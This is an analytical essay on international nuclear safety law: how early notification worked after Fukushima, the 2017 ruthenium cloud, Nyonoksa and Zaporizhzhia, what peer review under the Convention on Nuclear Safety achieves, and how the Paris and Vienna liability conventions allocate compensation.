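The 11:45 UTC entry in the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) reported Japan's assurance that the plant had shut down and that no release had been detected. The log did not mention until 19:30 UTC that the tsunami had disabled the emergency diesel generators needed for cooling. Early the next morning, the first explosion destroyed the upper part of a reactor building, and the IAEA sent its contact points an update about three hours later. Japan widened the evacuation zone from 10 to 20 kilometres that day and prepared to distribute iodine, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update* (2011).

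After this uneven start, Japan sent a lot of information, and by early June the IAEA had received more than 950 messages from it, out of some 1,100 documents on the alert website. There were still difficulties. A week after the earthquake, the agency's director general travelled to Tokyo and stressed the need for transparency and timely information. Prime Minister Naoto Kan promised to improve how Japan collected data and sent it abroad. The IAEA also stationed liaison officers in Tokyo to improve communication with NISA.

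Yet none of this counted as compulsory notification. In a footnote to its report, the IAEA states that Japan provided the information under Article 3, the voluntary clause, but gives no reason. Japan may have judged that the release could not matter for safety in another country, because the prevailing wind carried much of it over the Pacific. That position is hard to reconcile with Article 1, which requires only that a release affecting other countries be possible, as it surely was once several reactors had lost their cooling. The choice of article made little practical difference, because Japan was willing to share information and the IAEA's emergency system operates whether or not a state invokes the conventions. But it shows how much the classification of an accident depends on the government of the country where it happened.

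Japan did not formally invoke the Assistance Convention either. The IAEA offered help within about two hours of the earthquake and again the next day. Japan asked for experts in environmental monitoring and health on 15 March, and a day later the IAEA asked France and the United States, on Japan's behalf, for robots and remotely controlled vehicles.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017, a laboratory in Italy told the Ring of Five, an informal network of radiation laboratories now in 22 countries, that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air over Milan. This radioactive metal forms in nuclear fuel and loses half its radioactivity in about a year. No one had found it in the atmosphere since Chernobyl. Czech, Austrian and Norwegian laboratories reported similar findings the same day.

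No state had announced an accident when, on 7 October, the IAEA asked 43 countries for measurements and possible sources. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* explains that the agency wanted to analyse the data and, if necessary, recommend measures to protect the public. All the countries replied, and none declared an accident or knew of a source.

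The fullest reconstruction is *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019), by Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues. It uses more than 1,100 measurements of air and about 200 of fallout. The measurements came from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* (2019). Masson and colleagues estimated the release at 250 terabecquerels. The 1993 explosion at the Tomsk-7 reprocessing plant in Siberia released about half a terabecquerel of the same isotope, and Chernobyl released up to 73,000 terabecquerels.

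They worked out the origin largely by elimination. A damaged reactor would have released many other radioactive substances, but the filters held almost nothing except ruthenium. Medical sources contain far too little of it. They ruled out Russian officials' suggestion that a satellite with a ruthenium battery had burned up, because no satellite was missing and concentrations were lower on mountain tops than in the valleys below, the opposite of what debris from space would produce. They also ruled out Romania, which had the highest readings. Many stations along some 600 kilometres of the country detected the cloud at the same time, so it must already have travelled far enough to spread out, and it moved from east to west.

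Wind calculations traced the air at the Romanian station with the highest reading back to the southern Urals, where the Mayak complex reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. If Mayak was the source, the release happened between the evening of 25 September and noon on the 26th. The proportion of a second, shorter-lived ruthenium isotope indicated that the fuel had left a reactor less than two years earlier, unusually recently for fuel being reprocessed. The researchers suggested that Mayak might have been using it to make a strong radioactive source that an Italian physics laboratory had ordered.

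A later study, *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020), strengthened the case by examining stable ruthenium isotopes on an air filter from Vienna. The isotope ratios matched spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor, fuel that Mayak routinely reprocesses. They did not match weapons plutonium production.

Russia denied that Mayak was responsible. Its weather service acknowledged on 21 November that it had measured ruthenium in the southern Urals in late September, but Mayak immediately denied being the source. Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Mayak, said that none of its sites had had an incident, and the Russian government cited this statement in its reply to the IAEA. A Russian nuclear institute then set up a commission with foreign experts, which met twice in 2018 and found too little data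 to confirm any explanation.

The Russians' one serious argument was that a large release should have left heavy contamination around the plant. A French organisation took eight soil samples near Mayak, none from closer than 16 kilometres, and found a clear trace in only one. Masson and colleagues concede that deposits there were lower than one might expect, but reply that eight samples could easily have missed the path of the cloud and that scientists do not fully understand how volatile ruthenium settles. The wind data and the isotopes still make Mayak by far the most likely source, but no outsider has inspected the relevant part of the plant and published proof.

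Even if the ruthenium came from Mayak, Russia may not have broken the convention. The highest reading, in Romania, was still harmless to health. Russia could argue that the release had no safety significance for any other state, so Article 3 left it free to decide whether to report it. The stronger argument is that officials must judge the significance of a release when it happens, and managers who had just lost 250 terabecquerels could not have known how thinly the wind would spread the material. That argument assumes the managers noticed the release. Russia has not had to address these arguments because it denies that there was an accident.

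### An explosion at a missile range

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval testing range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom employees. The authorities in the nearby city of Severodvinsk posted a notice on their website about a brief rise in radiation, then removed it. Within days, several Russian stations in the network that monitors the nuclear test ban stopped sending data, and Russian officials said that sending it was voluntary. A Norwegian station near the border found a trace of radioactive iodine but could not link it to the explosion.

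Russia is not known to have notified anyone under the convention. Whether it had to depends partly on what exploded. American officials said that the Russians had been recovering a missile with a nuclear engine when a nuclear reaction began. If that is right, the convention applied, because it covers reactors "wherever located", even in a weapon. Rosatom said that its employees had been working on an isotope power source for a liquid-fuelled engine. A military device of that kind would fall outside the list in Article 1, and only the voluntary declaration of 1986 would apply. Either way, no other country appears to have received a significant dose, so Moscow could again have argued that the trigger was not met. Neighbouring countries had to judge the danger from a deleted notice and their own instruments.

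### Zaporizhzhia and the problem of a plant in a war

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, on 4 March 2022. Ukraine's regulator told the IAEA of the fighting within hours and has continued to report. In the first three years of the occupation, the plant repeatedly lost the outside electricity it needs for cooling, but monitors found no release that could have mattered abroad, so the duty to notify had probably not arisen.

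If the Zaporizhzhia plant released radioactive material, it would be unclear which government had to report it. Article 1 of the Early Notification Convention refers to facilities under a state's "jurisdiction or control". Ukraine still has legal jurisdiction over the plant, but Russia controls it, and both are parties to the convention. The natural reading is that both would have to notify. They would probably do so quickly and blame each other.

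Two conflicting notifications would be of limited use to Romania or Turkey, and the IAEA's verification procedure could not establish which was correct. Since September 2022 the agency has kept its own experts at the plant, who can report what they observe, although they have not had access to every part of the site. Their presence depends on the consent of both sides, not on any right under the Early Notification Convention. In a June 2022 press release reposted by the online forum FluTrackers (2022), the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, nonetheless connected its work in Ukraine with the two emergency conventions. The conventions at least supplied the contact points and procedures the agency used when it began that work.

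### Does the treaty work, or do the air filters?

Supporters of the convention can point to a change since 1986, when Soviet officials had no agreed procedure for telling other countries about an accident. Each government now has a designated office, a standard form and a phone number in Vienna that is answered at all hours. Slovenia reported a leak that it could have kept to itself, and Japan sent hundreds of messages that it did not regard as compulsory. Under the convention, states seem to have developed a habit of reporting more than the law requires.

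But it is hard to say how much of this the convention caused. Television had shown the tsunami live, and the IAEA telephoned Japan before Japan telephoned it. As an open society with a large export trade, Japan would have had to explain itself anyway. The Krško incident happened in a small country surrounded by EU partners. In both cases, the treaties mainly helped governments that were already willing to talk share information faster and in a form others could use.

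The ruthenium affair supports the sceptics. Scientists discovered the release through an informal network, and a denial was enough to end the official inquiry without an answer. Laboratories could at least establish that a release had happened, because radioactive material leaves a physical trace, which an AI incident may not. But detection is slower and less informative than notification. Many European stations change their filters only once a week, and the cloud had been over Romania for three days before the Italian message went out. If it had contained dangerous amounts of iodine-131, people would already have been drinking contaminated milk. Laboratories also could not determine from the filters whether the release had ended, which the operator would have known at once.

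There is too little evidence to calculate how often states comply. Nobody can count the accidents that states concealed successfully, and the duty to notify does not cover accidents whose effects stay within one country. The known cases of apparent silence also come from one country and did little or no harm abroad. Since 1986, no government is known to have hidden a release that endangered its neighbours, but there may have been no such release.

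The cases suggest that detection makes the convention more effective for large accidents. A government that has lost control of a reactor knows that foreign air filters will pick up the release within days, so it gains little by keeping quiet and may lose much trust. This reasoning is weaker for a modest release whose source can be disputed, and weaker still when the accident involves a military secret. Mayak and Nyonoksa fit this pattern.

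The parties could close one gap by requiring a state to answer questions about a suspected release even if it had not reported one. Under Article 14, such an amendment would need the support of two-thirds of all parties and would bind only the states that agreed to it, so a government that wanted to stay silent could opt out.

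## What does peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety achieve?

The Early Notification Convention matters only once something has gone wrong. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994 to make accidents less likely, and it entered into force in October 1996. Parties promise to regulate their nuclear power plants properly and to explain how they do so in peer reviews every three years. Japan took part in these reviews for years before Fukushima even though its regulator was too close to the industry, so it is reasonable to ask how much they achieve.

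### General duties and no foreign inspectors

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each party to license and inspect its nuclear plants and to be able to suspend or revoke a licence. Each state must give its regulator enough authority, staff and money, and keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Operators must assess a plant's safety before building it and throughout its life. Each state must ensure that emergency plans exist and are tested, and must give nearby countries the information they need for their own plans. It must also have a procedure for consulting neighbours that a new plant could affect.

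The treaty sets no numerical standards for these duties, such as a minimum height for a sea wall or a maximum probability of a meltdown. Its preamble commits the parties to "fundamental safety principles" and leaves detailed standards to the IAEA's voluntary guidelines. Each state's own regulator carries out the inspections the treaty requires. Parties that disagree about the treaty's meaning must consult each other at a meeting, with no provision for arbitration or a court. The negotiators called the result an "incentive Convention". Canada's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, says in its publication *Convention on Nuclear Safety* that the treaty is "not designed for controls and sanctions".

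The convention sets general duties partly because governments want to protect their sovereignty. Its preamble reaffirms that responsibility for a plant's safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over it, and governments have defended that position since. After Fukushima, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA reviews and standards compulsory, but China, India and the United States rejected the idea as an intrusion, according to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015). Detailed rules would also have kept some states out, because a rule that suits a new reactor may be impossible for one from the 1970s to meet. The convention needed those states, since it could not enter into force until 17 states with experience of running a reactor had joined. General duties made it easy to join. By 2015 Iran was the only country with nuclear power plants that had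 not, and it was still not a party in April 2026.

Article 6, on existing plants, shows how much the negotiators conceded to keep every country in the treaty. A state must urgently make "all reasonably practicable improvements" to an unsafe plant. If it cannot upgrade the plant, the state should plan to shut the plant down as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects when setting the date. A government could run a dangerous reactor for years under these terms without clearly breaking the treaty.

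The convention covers only civil nuclear power plants on land, so it excludes military reactors, research reactors and reprocessing complexes such as Mayak.

### One review cycle: the example of Canada

Each party first writes a national report on how it carries out each article of the convention. Canada's tenth report covered the three years to March 2025. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) wrote it with the power companies and other government bodies and submitted it in September 2025. The parties then had until mid-December to send each other written questions, and until mid-March 2026 to answer them. Canada received 161 questions from 30 parties and sent 254 questions to 22 parties, according to the CNSC staff presentation *Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

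Canada publishes its answers to other countries' questions. Those from the previous cycle, in CNSC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) Questions and Answers for Canada*, give an idea of the range of questions. The most pointed came from India, which runs reactors of a similar type. At the Bruce plant in Ontario, hydrogen had built up in the pressure tubes that hold the fuel. One sample contained 211 parts per million, while the licence limit was 120. India asked whether Canada would change the way it measured hydrogen, and Canada replied that the plant now took more samples from the affected part of the tubes. India also asked when the build-up began. Canada did not know for certain, but early modelling suggested that it began after about ten years of operation.

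Other questions were gentler. Norway asked whether Canada practised for emergencies with its neighbours, and Canada described exercises with American officials at the Point Lepreau plant. South Korea asked for two examples of problems the regulator had found in new reactor designs. Canada described the kinds of problem but would not discuss specific designs, because the information belonged to the vendors. Bulgaria asked how the regulator had kept its staff motivated during the pandemic, and Romania only complimented Canada on a comprehensive report.

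India's exchange with Canada shows peer review at its most useful, because Indian engineers learned about a defect that their own reactors might have. But India knew of the high reading only because Canada had put it in its report. Reviewers have no independent way to find out what a government has left out.

The parties then meet in Vienna for two weeks. In 2026 they spent the first week in seven country groups, each a mix of states with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Canada's group included Ukraine, Romania, Italy, Ghana and Zimbabwe, and a French regulator chaired it. Each country gives a presentation and answers further questions. The group's rapporteur drafts the findings, and the group must agree on a country review report by consensus. The glossary in CNSC's *Country Review Report for Canada by Country Group 4* defines a "challenge" as a difficult issue for the country or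 a weakness it needs to remedy. The country must report on its challenges at the next meeting. A "suggestion" is an action needed to carry out the convention better. Groups also award "good practices" and "areas of good performance".

At the 2026 review, Canada still had four open challenges from earlier meetings. The group reviewing it closed two of them, on Ontario's nuclear emergency plan and on the regulator's capacity to assess new kinds of reactor. It left the other two open, on federal emergency guidance and on coordination between departments over environmental assessments. It also added a challenge to finish carrying out the recommendations of an independent assessment of the regulator's safety culture.

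So another assessment had already found the one new weakness the group identified. CNSC staff observed that the peer review was "not always robust", for example because parties sometimes draft their own challenges. Canada's 2023 presentation had included proposals for future challenges. This practice can be useful, because a regulator usually knows its own problems best, and a public commitment in Vienna may help it get money from its finance ministry. But it also means that the process works best for states that want to be corrected.

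Much of the review also takes place in private. The treaty makes the debates confidential and protects commercial and security information. The parties must publish a summary report at the end of the meeting, but it covers common issues and does not judge individual countries. The IAEA posts national reports online 90 days after the meeting unless the country concerned objects, in which case people there cannot use them to hold their regulator to account. Canada chooses to publish its report, its answers and its country review report, so Canadian journalists and campaigners can hold the regulator to them.

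### Who took part in 2026

The tenth review meeting took place from 13 to 24 April 2026. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) counts 98 parties, of which 87 attended. Eight of those attending gave no presentation. Thirteen parties submitted no national report and another eleven submitted theirs late, in some cases too late for other parties to review.

None of the thirteen parties with missing reports has a nuclear power plant, so no reactor went unexamined as a result. The late reports are more worrying because they included one from China, which has one of the largest reactor fleets in the world. The parties asked 5,481 written questions and received 5,246 answers on time and 156 late. The other 79 questions got no answer. A third of the parties asked no questions, though Mexico was the only one of these with an operating plant.

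Countries submitted 85 national reports in this cycle, up from the 79 that World Nuclear News' *IAEA calls for ‘commitment and vigilance’ on safety* gives for 2017. But membership has also grown, largely through states without reactors, and the 2026 meeting complained that a relatively high number of parties had only partly met their review obligations. The presidents of the two previous meetings had made much the same complaint.

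The groups identified 164 challenges, 57 suggestions, 22 good practices and 207 areas of good performance. These totals are a poor measure of how safe the plants are. A checklist was supposed to make the positive findings consistent, but the parties noticed that the groups still applied different standards.

The sharpest dispute was over the Zaporizhzhia plant. One party, evidently Ukraine, told the others that it could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the UK Government blamed Russia's presence at the plant for preventing Ukraine's authorities from regulating it. The French regulator, ASNR, recalls in *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that the opposing positions on Ukraine took up much of the debate over the summary report. The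 text the parties finally adopted does not identify who took the plant. Because the summary needs consensus, Russia could block any wording that did.

The meeting also decided to survey the parties on whether the process is effective and to consider how to discuss which new reactor types the convention should cover. The next review meeting is due in April 2029.

### What reviewers noticed in Japan before Fukushima

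Japan submitted its reports and answered questions like the other parties. In the report it filed in 2010, Japan asserted that it "has ensured implementation" of the convention. Hibbs concludes that it had not, particularly on regulatory independence and plant siting. The other parties were due to discuss the report in April 2011, the month after the tsunami. Their comments to Japan at earlier meetings are confidential.

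In a different kind of review, the IAEA sends teams of experienced regulators to countries that request it, to compare their regulation with the agency's safety standards. Ten experts from nine countries, with IAEA staff, visited Japan from 25 to 30 June 2007. Japan's regulator at the time, NISA, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. The IAEA's public report, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), nevertheless describes NISA as "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy agency. The team suggested only that the law could make this independence clearer in future.

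The team more firmly recommended that Japan clarify who did what between NISA and a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, because their responsibilities seemed "intertwined". The Commission wrote safety guides and double-checked NISA's licensing work. The team also praised Japan for continually improving its nuclear laws.

The 2007 IAEA team told Japan that its regulator was independent in practice. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) therefore gave the team too much credit when it claimed, after the accident, that the IAEA had already told Japan to safeguard the regulator's independence. The team did make a recommendation on the two bodies' roles, but Japan does not seem to have dealt with it. The roles were still a source of concern four years later, according to The Japan Times' *Risk of tsunami underestimated* (2011). A Japanese regulator, Masakazu Shima,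 said in 2016 that the 2007 mission had also raised problems with inspections and that Japan had never acted on them (Claims Journal, 2016). Japan also did not invite the team back before the accident for the usual follow-up, which would have shown how little had changed.

The visitors did not report the more serious failure. NISA had allowed some safety requirements to be voluntary and others to slip, according to a Japanese inquiry commission whose findings Nuclear Engineering International summarised. In 2006 NISA ordered power companies to recheck their plants' earthquake resistance by 2009. TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, submitted incomplete interim reports and decided internally to postpone the rest until 2016. NISA told TEPCO it had a lot of work to do, but it had done none of that work on the plant's first three reactors when the earthquake struck.

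In fairness to the 2007 team, the deadline was still two years away when it visited. The team had six days and relied heavily on documents and a self-assessment that NISA had prepared. Such a review can establish whether a regulator formally has the right powers, but it is much harder to observe whether the regulator gives way when a company objects. The IAEA says that these missions are "neither an inspection nor an audit".

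### How a Swiss amendment became the Vienna Declaration

Switzerland tried to put a more concrete requirement into the convention. Its proposal of December 2013 would have required designers and builders to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that would contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. The proposal ran into trouble over its next sentence, "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants".

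European governments had long required power companies to upgrade old reactors, and the companies could pass on the cost in tightly regulated electricity markets. The United States had relied more on cheaper measures, which its industry and regulators considered effective. Hibbs explains that American experts thought many older plants might have to close if the convention required major rebuilding. The nuclear safety expert Edwin Lyman told Swissinfo that cheap natural gas was already putting financial pressure on the American nuclear industry. The US government also feared that the amendment would make the country look less serious about safety. Reactor makers worried that a detailed requirement might favour a competitor, because their designs dealt with a molten core in different ways.

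Dahl's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* reports that the United States lobbied against the proposal and that Russia and Canada also signalled their opposition. Russia had proposed compulsory standards in 2011 but was now resisting a fairly mild one. At the review meeting in April 2014, two-thirds of the parties voting still agreed to call a special conference on the amendment. American officials complained that the Europeans had ambushed them with the vote.

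A working group then met eight times under Rafael Grossi, at the time Argentina's ambassador in Vienna. Its members wanted the conference to proceed by consensus, so opponents did not need a majority to block a proposal. The group prepared a declaration instead, and the conference adopted it on 9 February 2015 after a single day. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) contains the text.

The Vienna Declaration sets out three principles to guide the parties "as appropriate". States are to design new plants to avoid radioactive releases that are early or large enough to require long-term protective measures. They are to reassess existing plants regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. Their national rules are to take account of the IAEA's standards.

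For old reactors this added little to the law. Article 6 already required reasonably practicable improvements, and Article 14 already required safety assessments throughout a plant's life. The new parts were a clear aim for those improvements and an agreement to report on it at every review meeting. In 2026 the parties reaffirmed the principles and, judging their own conduct, found that their national reports confirmed "continued alignment" with them.

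Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, called the resistance "mainly politically motivated", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. He also acknowledged, in World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*, that too many countries could not have ratified the amendment for domestic reasons. His agency, ENSI, defended the compromise declaration, arguing that opponents could have refused to ratify a stricter text, whereas the declaration had everyone's support and could take effect at once. The French regulator called the outcome a setback because it did not strengthen any legal obligation.

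The Swiss defence is partly persuasive. An amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties and would have bound only those that ratified it. These would mostly have been European countries that already upgraded their plants. The amendment would not have covered the old American and Russian reactors it was aimed at.

### Reviews by operators and by the European Union

Power companies have their own review system. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989, because they had learned from Chernobyl that an accident at one plant could discredit the whole industry. WANO sends experienced staff from other companies to spend weeks at a plant, watching the control room, following maintenance crews and interviewing workers. They can notice that operators skip a step in a procedure, a detail that no national report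 would contain. After Fukushima, the members decided that every plant should have such a review about every four years.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) gives its peer review findings to the plant's owner in confidence. This makes people more willing to talk, but a neighbouring government never learns what the team found. WANO also has no legal power to make its members, which included the Fukushima operator TEPCO, fix the problems.

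The European Union's reviews are more public than the Convention's. In 2011, after Fukushima, the EU began "stress tests" of its nuclear power plants, and Switzerland and Ukraine joined in. Operators had to answer the same questions about every plant: what would happen in an earthquake or flood worse than the plant was built to withstand, how long it could last without electricity or cooling water, and how its staff would manage a severe accident. National regulators checked the operators' assessments, then teams from other countries reviewed the results and visited selected plants. The reports were public. No country had to close a reactor, but almost every plant needed improvements, which the European Commission estimated would cost €10 billion to €25 billion in total.

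The EU then made part of this permanent. A directive of July 2014, seven months before the Vienna Declaration, set a binding safety objective much like Switzerland's for new reactors. For older reactors, the objective is a reference for reasonably practicable improvements. The directive also requires member states to review one technical topic together at least every six years. They began with reactor ageing in 2017, followed by fire protection in 2023. The Commission can take a government that ignores the directive to the EU's Court of Justice.

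These reviews have two advantages over those in Vienna. Every country answers the same narrow question, so a weak answer is easy to spot, and a court can enforce the general duty to regulate. The common questions would be easy to copy elsewhere, but the court depends on a union whose members had accepted its authority decades earlier.

### Is review without sanctions a ritual?

The critics' case is strong. Parties face no consequences for submitting a report late or not at all, and some write the criticism of themselves. Any state that the summary report might embarrass can block it. The one country that later had a major accident had declared itself fully compliant months before. Hibbs thinks the convention may well have raised standards but says nobody can measure by how much.

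Still, some findings have led to changes. In 2014, reviewers gave Canada the challenge of updating its guidelines for protecting the public during a nuclear emergency. The Government of Canada (2022) reported to a later meeting that Health Canada had published new guidance in response. The reviewers then set a further challenge to update that guidance, one of two they left open in 2026. Canada might have written the guidance anyway, since Fukushima had made governments look at their emergency plans. But the reviewers were still following up twelve years later, after public attention had moved on.

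The IAEA's missions offer similar evidence. A team that visited Canada in 2019 made four recommendations and 16 suggestions, and a follow-up team found in June 2024 that Canada had addressed most of them (IAEA, 2024). The advice is more specific than a "challenge" from a review meeting in Vienna, and the follow-up visit gives the government a date by which to act.

Japan abolished its nuclear regulator, NISA, in 2012 and created a new one outside the economy ministry, a change that owed far more to the Fukushima accident than to any review. An IAEA team of 24 experts assessed the new regulator in January 2016. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the team found it independent and transparent but short of technical competence. The team also criticised the inspection system as too rigid. Philippe Jamet, who had attended the end of the 2007 mission as an IAEA director, said that inspectors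 "should be allowed to go where they want".

This time Japan acted. Its parliament changed the law in 2017, and a new system began in April 2020, giving inspectors free access to plants. The IAEA had no more power over Japan in 2016 than in 2007, but the new regulator had to win back public trust. Its head accepted the criticism at once, so the IAEA's advice gave him support for a reform he already needed.

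## Who pays under the Paris and Vienna liability conventions?

Peer review may make accidents rarer, but it doesn't compensate the victims when one happens. After Chernobyl, foreign farmers could find no defendant except the Soviet state, and no court could make it pay. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 let victims go to a national court and sue the company that runs the reactor. The company must pay even if it did nothing wrong. In return, the law may limit how much it pays, its suppliers owe victims nothing, and victims normally have to sue in the country where the accident happened.

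### An American law to get reactors built

The bargain began in the United States in the mid-1950s, when the government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Nobody could say how likely a serious accident was, and insurers had no past claims from which to calculate a premium. Manufacturers such as Westinghouse told Congress that they could not go ahead if a single accident might ruin them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required a power company to buy as much liability insurance as the market would sell, then $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and nobody owed the victims anything beyond $560 million.

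Under the Act, people could still sue the maker of a faulty part, but the power company's insurance and the government's promise covered whoever was liable, so the maker would not have to pay itself. Lawyers call this economic channelling. At first, victims still had to prove negligence where state law required it. In 1966, Congress made companies give up most of their defences against claims from a very large accident. In 1975, it began to replace the government's promise with a levy on all reactor owners after an accident.

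American manufacturers also hoped to sell reactors in Europe, where the Act did not protect them. European negotiators adopted the Act's liability limit and compulsory insurance, but protected suppliers more simply, by making it impossible to sue them.

### Strict liability and channelling

Suppose a valve from an American manufacturer fails in a French reactor, and the Swiss authorities stop a farmer from selling milk because of the fallout. Under ordinary law, the farmer would have to find out whether the power company, the valve maker or an engineering firm had been careless, and each would blame the others. They would hold the evidence in their files, and he would not understand the technology.

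Liability under the Paris Convention is strict, so a victim needs to prove only that the accident caused his loss. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), a commentary that the parties agreed on, gives two reasons for this rule. Negligence is hard to prove in such a complex industry, and those running a plant can take precautions while their neighbours cannot protect themselves. The power company therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that a stranger caused the accident. For example, it is normally still liable if thieves steal radioactive material from the plant and the material harms someone.

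Victims must still prove that the accident caused their harm. Laboratory tests could link the farmer's milk to the accident, but a cancer patient would have the same difficulty proving cause as patients did after Chernobyl.

Both conventions direct every claim to the operator, the person or company that the state has designated as responsible for the installation, under a rule called channelling. The Swiss farmer cannot sue the valve maker, even if the valve was plainly defective. The French power company generally cannot recover what it paid from the valve maker either. It can recover the money only if their contract expressly allows it, or from an individual who meant to cause the damage, but not from that individual's employer.

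The parties' commentary gives two reasons for channelling liability to the operator. It avoids long disputes among possible defendants, and it makes better use of limited insurance. If victims could sue suppliers, every supplier would need its own cover against the same accident, and each policy would use up some of the limited amount that insurers were willing to risk. When victims can sue only the operator, insurers can use that full amount to cover the operator.

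Both reasons are sound, but the rule also greatly benefited suppliers. Victims lost the right to sue a supplier that might be richer than the operator and more to blame. They also lost the right to sue the operator for ordinary negligence, because it is liable for nuclear damage only under the convention. In *The reform of the Paris Convention on Third Party Liability*, which discusses the 2004 reforms, Dussart Desart mentions the accusation that some of the principles "were also designed to protect an industry in its infancy". The commentary hardly denies this, since it lists exempting builders and suppliers among the regime's main objectives.

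The nuclear industry is no longer young, but it still has an argument for the rule that only the operator is liable to victims. *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, published by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, points out that an operator follows the construction of its plant for years and then monitors every detail of its working, so it can find faults for itself in a way that a car buyer cannot. That is true of many faults, though surely not of a hidden flaw in a casting. Victims cannot claim against suppliers for such flaws, so the law has to rely on regulators and contracts to keep suppliers careful.

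A 2010 Indian law let nuclear operators recover compensation from the makers of defective equipment, and for years afterwards foreign companies held back from building reactors there. According to the World Nuclear Association, a 2025 act brought Indian law closer to the international principles. Germany compromised when it joined the Paris Convention. It reserved the right to keep suppliers liable, provided that the operator's insurance or the state covered them fully, which is close to the American method.

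When operators send fuel or waste to one another across borders, the sender is normally liable until another operator takes over the liability by written contract or takes charge of the material. Under the revised Paris Convention, only an operator with a direct economic interest in the material may take over the liability. Otherwise companies could cut their insurance costs by assigning liability for a shipment to an operator in a country with a low liability limit.

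### What victims can claim for

The original Paris Convention covered death, injury and damage to property. The version in force since 2022, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended* (2005) sets out, adds four kinds of loss: economic loss that follows from a person's own injury or damaged property, the cost of restoring a damaged environment, income lost because people can no longer use that environment, and the cost of preventive measures. National law determines the extent of compensation for each, but it may not exclude any of them.

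Coverage of preventive measures matters most for damage like that Chernobyl caused abroad, much of which came from government bans on food. The revised convention covers both the cost of such measures and the further losses they cause, so a ban no longer breaks the causal link between the accident and the farmer's loss. The court must still find the measure reasonable, and an operator could argue that the Swiss ban was stricter than the danger required.

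The commentary gives a few examples to show the limits on who can claim. Fishermen can claim for a contaminated catch that they never owned, but the shop that sells them supplies cannot, because its loss is too remote. A hotel beside a contaminated beach can claim if its business depends on guests using the beach. If a ship carrying nuclear material runs aground but releases none of it, hotels receive no compensation for guests who stay away out of fear.

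### The limit on liability and the insurers' part in it

Operators and their investors wanted a limit on liability so that one accident could not destroy a company. Insurers wanted one because they can't write a policy for an unknown sum. A reactor accident would also bring thousands of claims at once, whereas insurance normally depends on many small, unrelated risks.

Insurers dealt with this by forming national pools, in which each company takes a small share of every nuclear risk. Britain formed its pool in 1956, and more than 20 countries have followed. The French pool, Assuratome, has 33 members, according to the insurer AXA XL's page *Nuclear energy*. *NTPL Insurance Capacity Available*, a study for the European Commission, describes how the pools also reinsure one another. Insurers in several countries might therefore help pay a claim against a French operator. The parties to the Paris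 convention regarded uniform liability rules as essential to this cooperation, since a foreign insurer has to know what it is promising to pay for.

The operator must hold insurance or another financial guarantee for the required amount, so that victims can collect what they are owed. The insurer must give the authorities at least two months' notice before cancelling the policy. If the insurer goes bankrupt or the policy does not cover enough, the state where the plant is located (the installation state) must provide the money up to the treaty minimum. Victims could not count on these protections under ordinary law, where a judgment against a bankrupt company may be worthless.

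In exchange, they gave up the right to be paid in full. Critics call the limit a subsidy, because a company that will never pay for the worst damage does not bear the full cost of the risk it creates. The World Nuclear Association rejects the word and compares the state's role to its role as insurer of last resort for the rest of society. Yet the association itself says that "beyond a certain level, risk had to be socialized", which is a fair description of a subsidy. A government may have good reasons to grant one, but the company still benefits from it.

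The revised Paris Convention sets only a minimum for operators' liability, so a state may make its operators liable without limit, as some have done. Even in those countries, an operator's insurance is capped, and beyond the cap victims depend on the operator's own assets. Few power companies have enough assets to pay for an accident on the scale of Chernobyl.

Victims also have limited time to claim. Some cancers take decades to appear, but insurers dislike holding reserves for years against claims that may never come. The original Paris and Vienna conventions gave victims ten years from the accident for every kind of loss. The revised Paris text keeps ten years for damage to property and the environment but allows thirty for death and injury. Within those periods, national law may require victims to sue within a set time, never less than three years, after they knew or should have known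 of the damage and who was liable. The World Nuclear Association considers thirty-year cover commercially uninsurable. If it is right, the installation state will have to bear that part of the risk.

### One court for everyone

Only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims, and under the revised Paris Convention that country must choose a single court for all of them. This is close to unavoidable when the operator's liability is capped. If courts in France, Switzerland and Italy each awarded damages separately, the total could exceed the cap, and payments to the first claimants to win might leave nothing for the rest.

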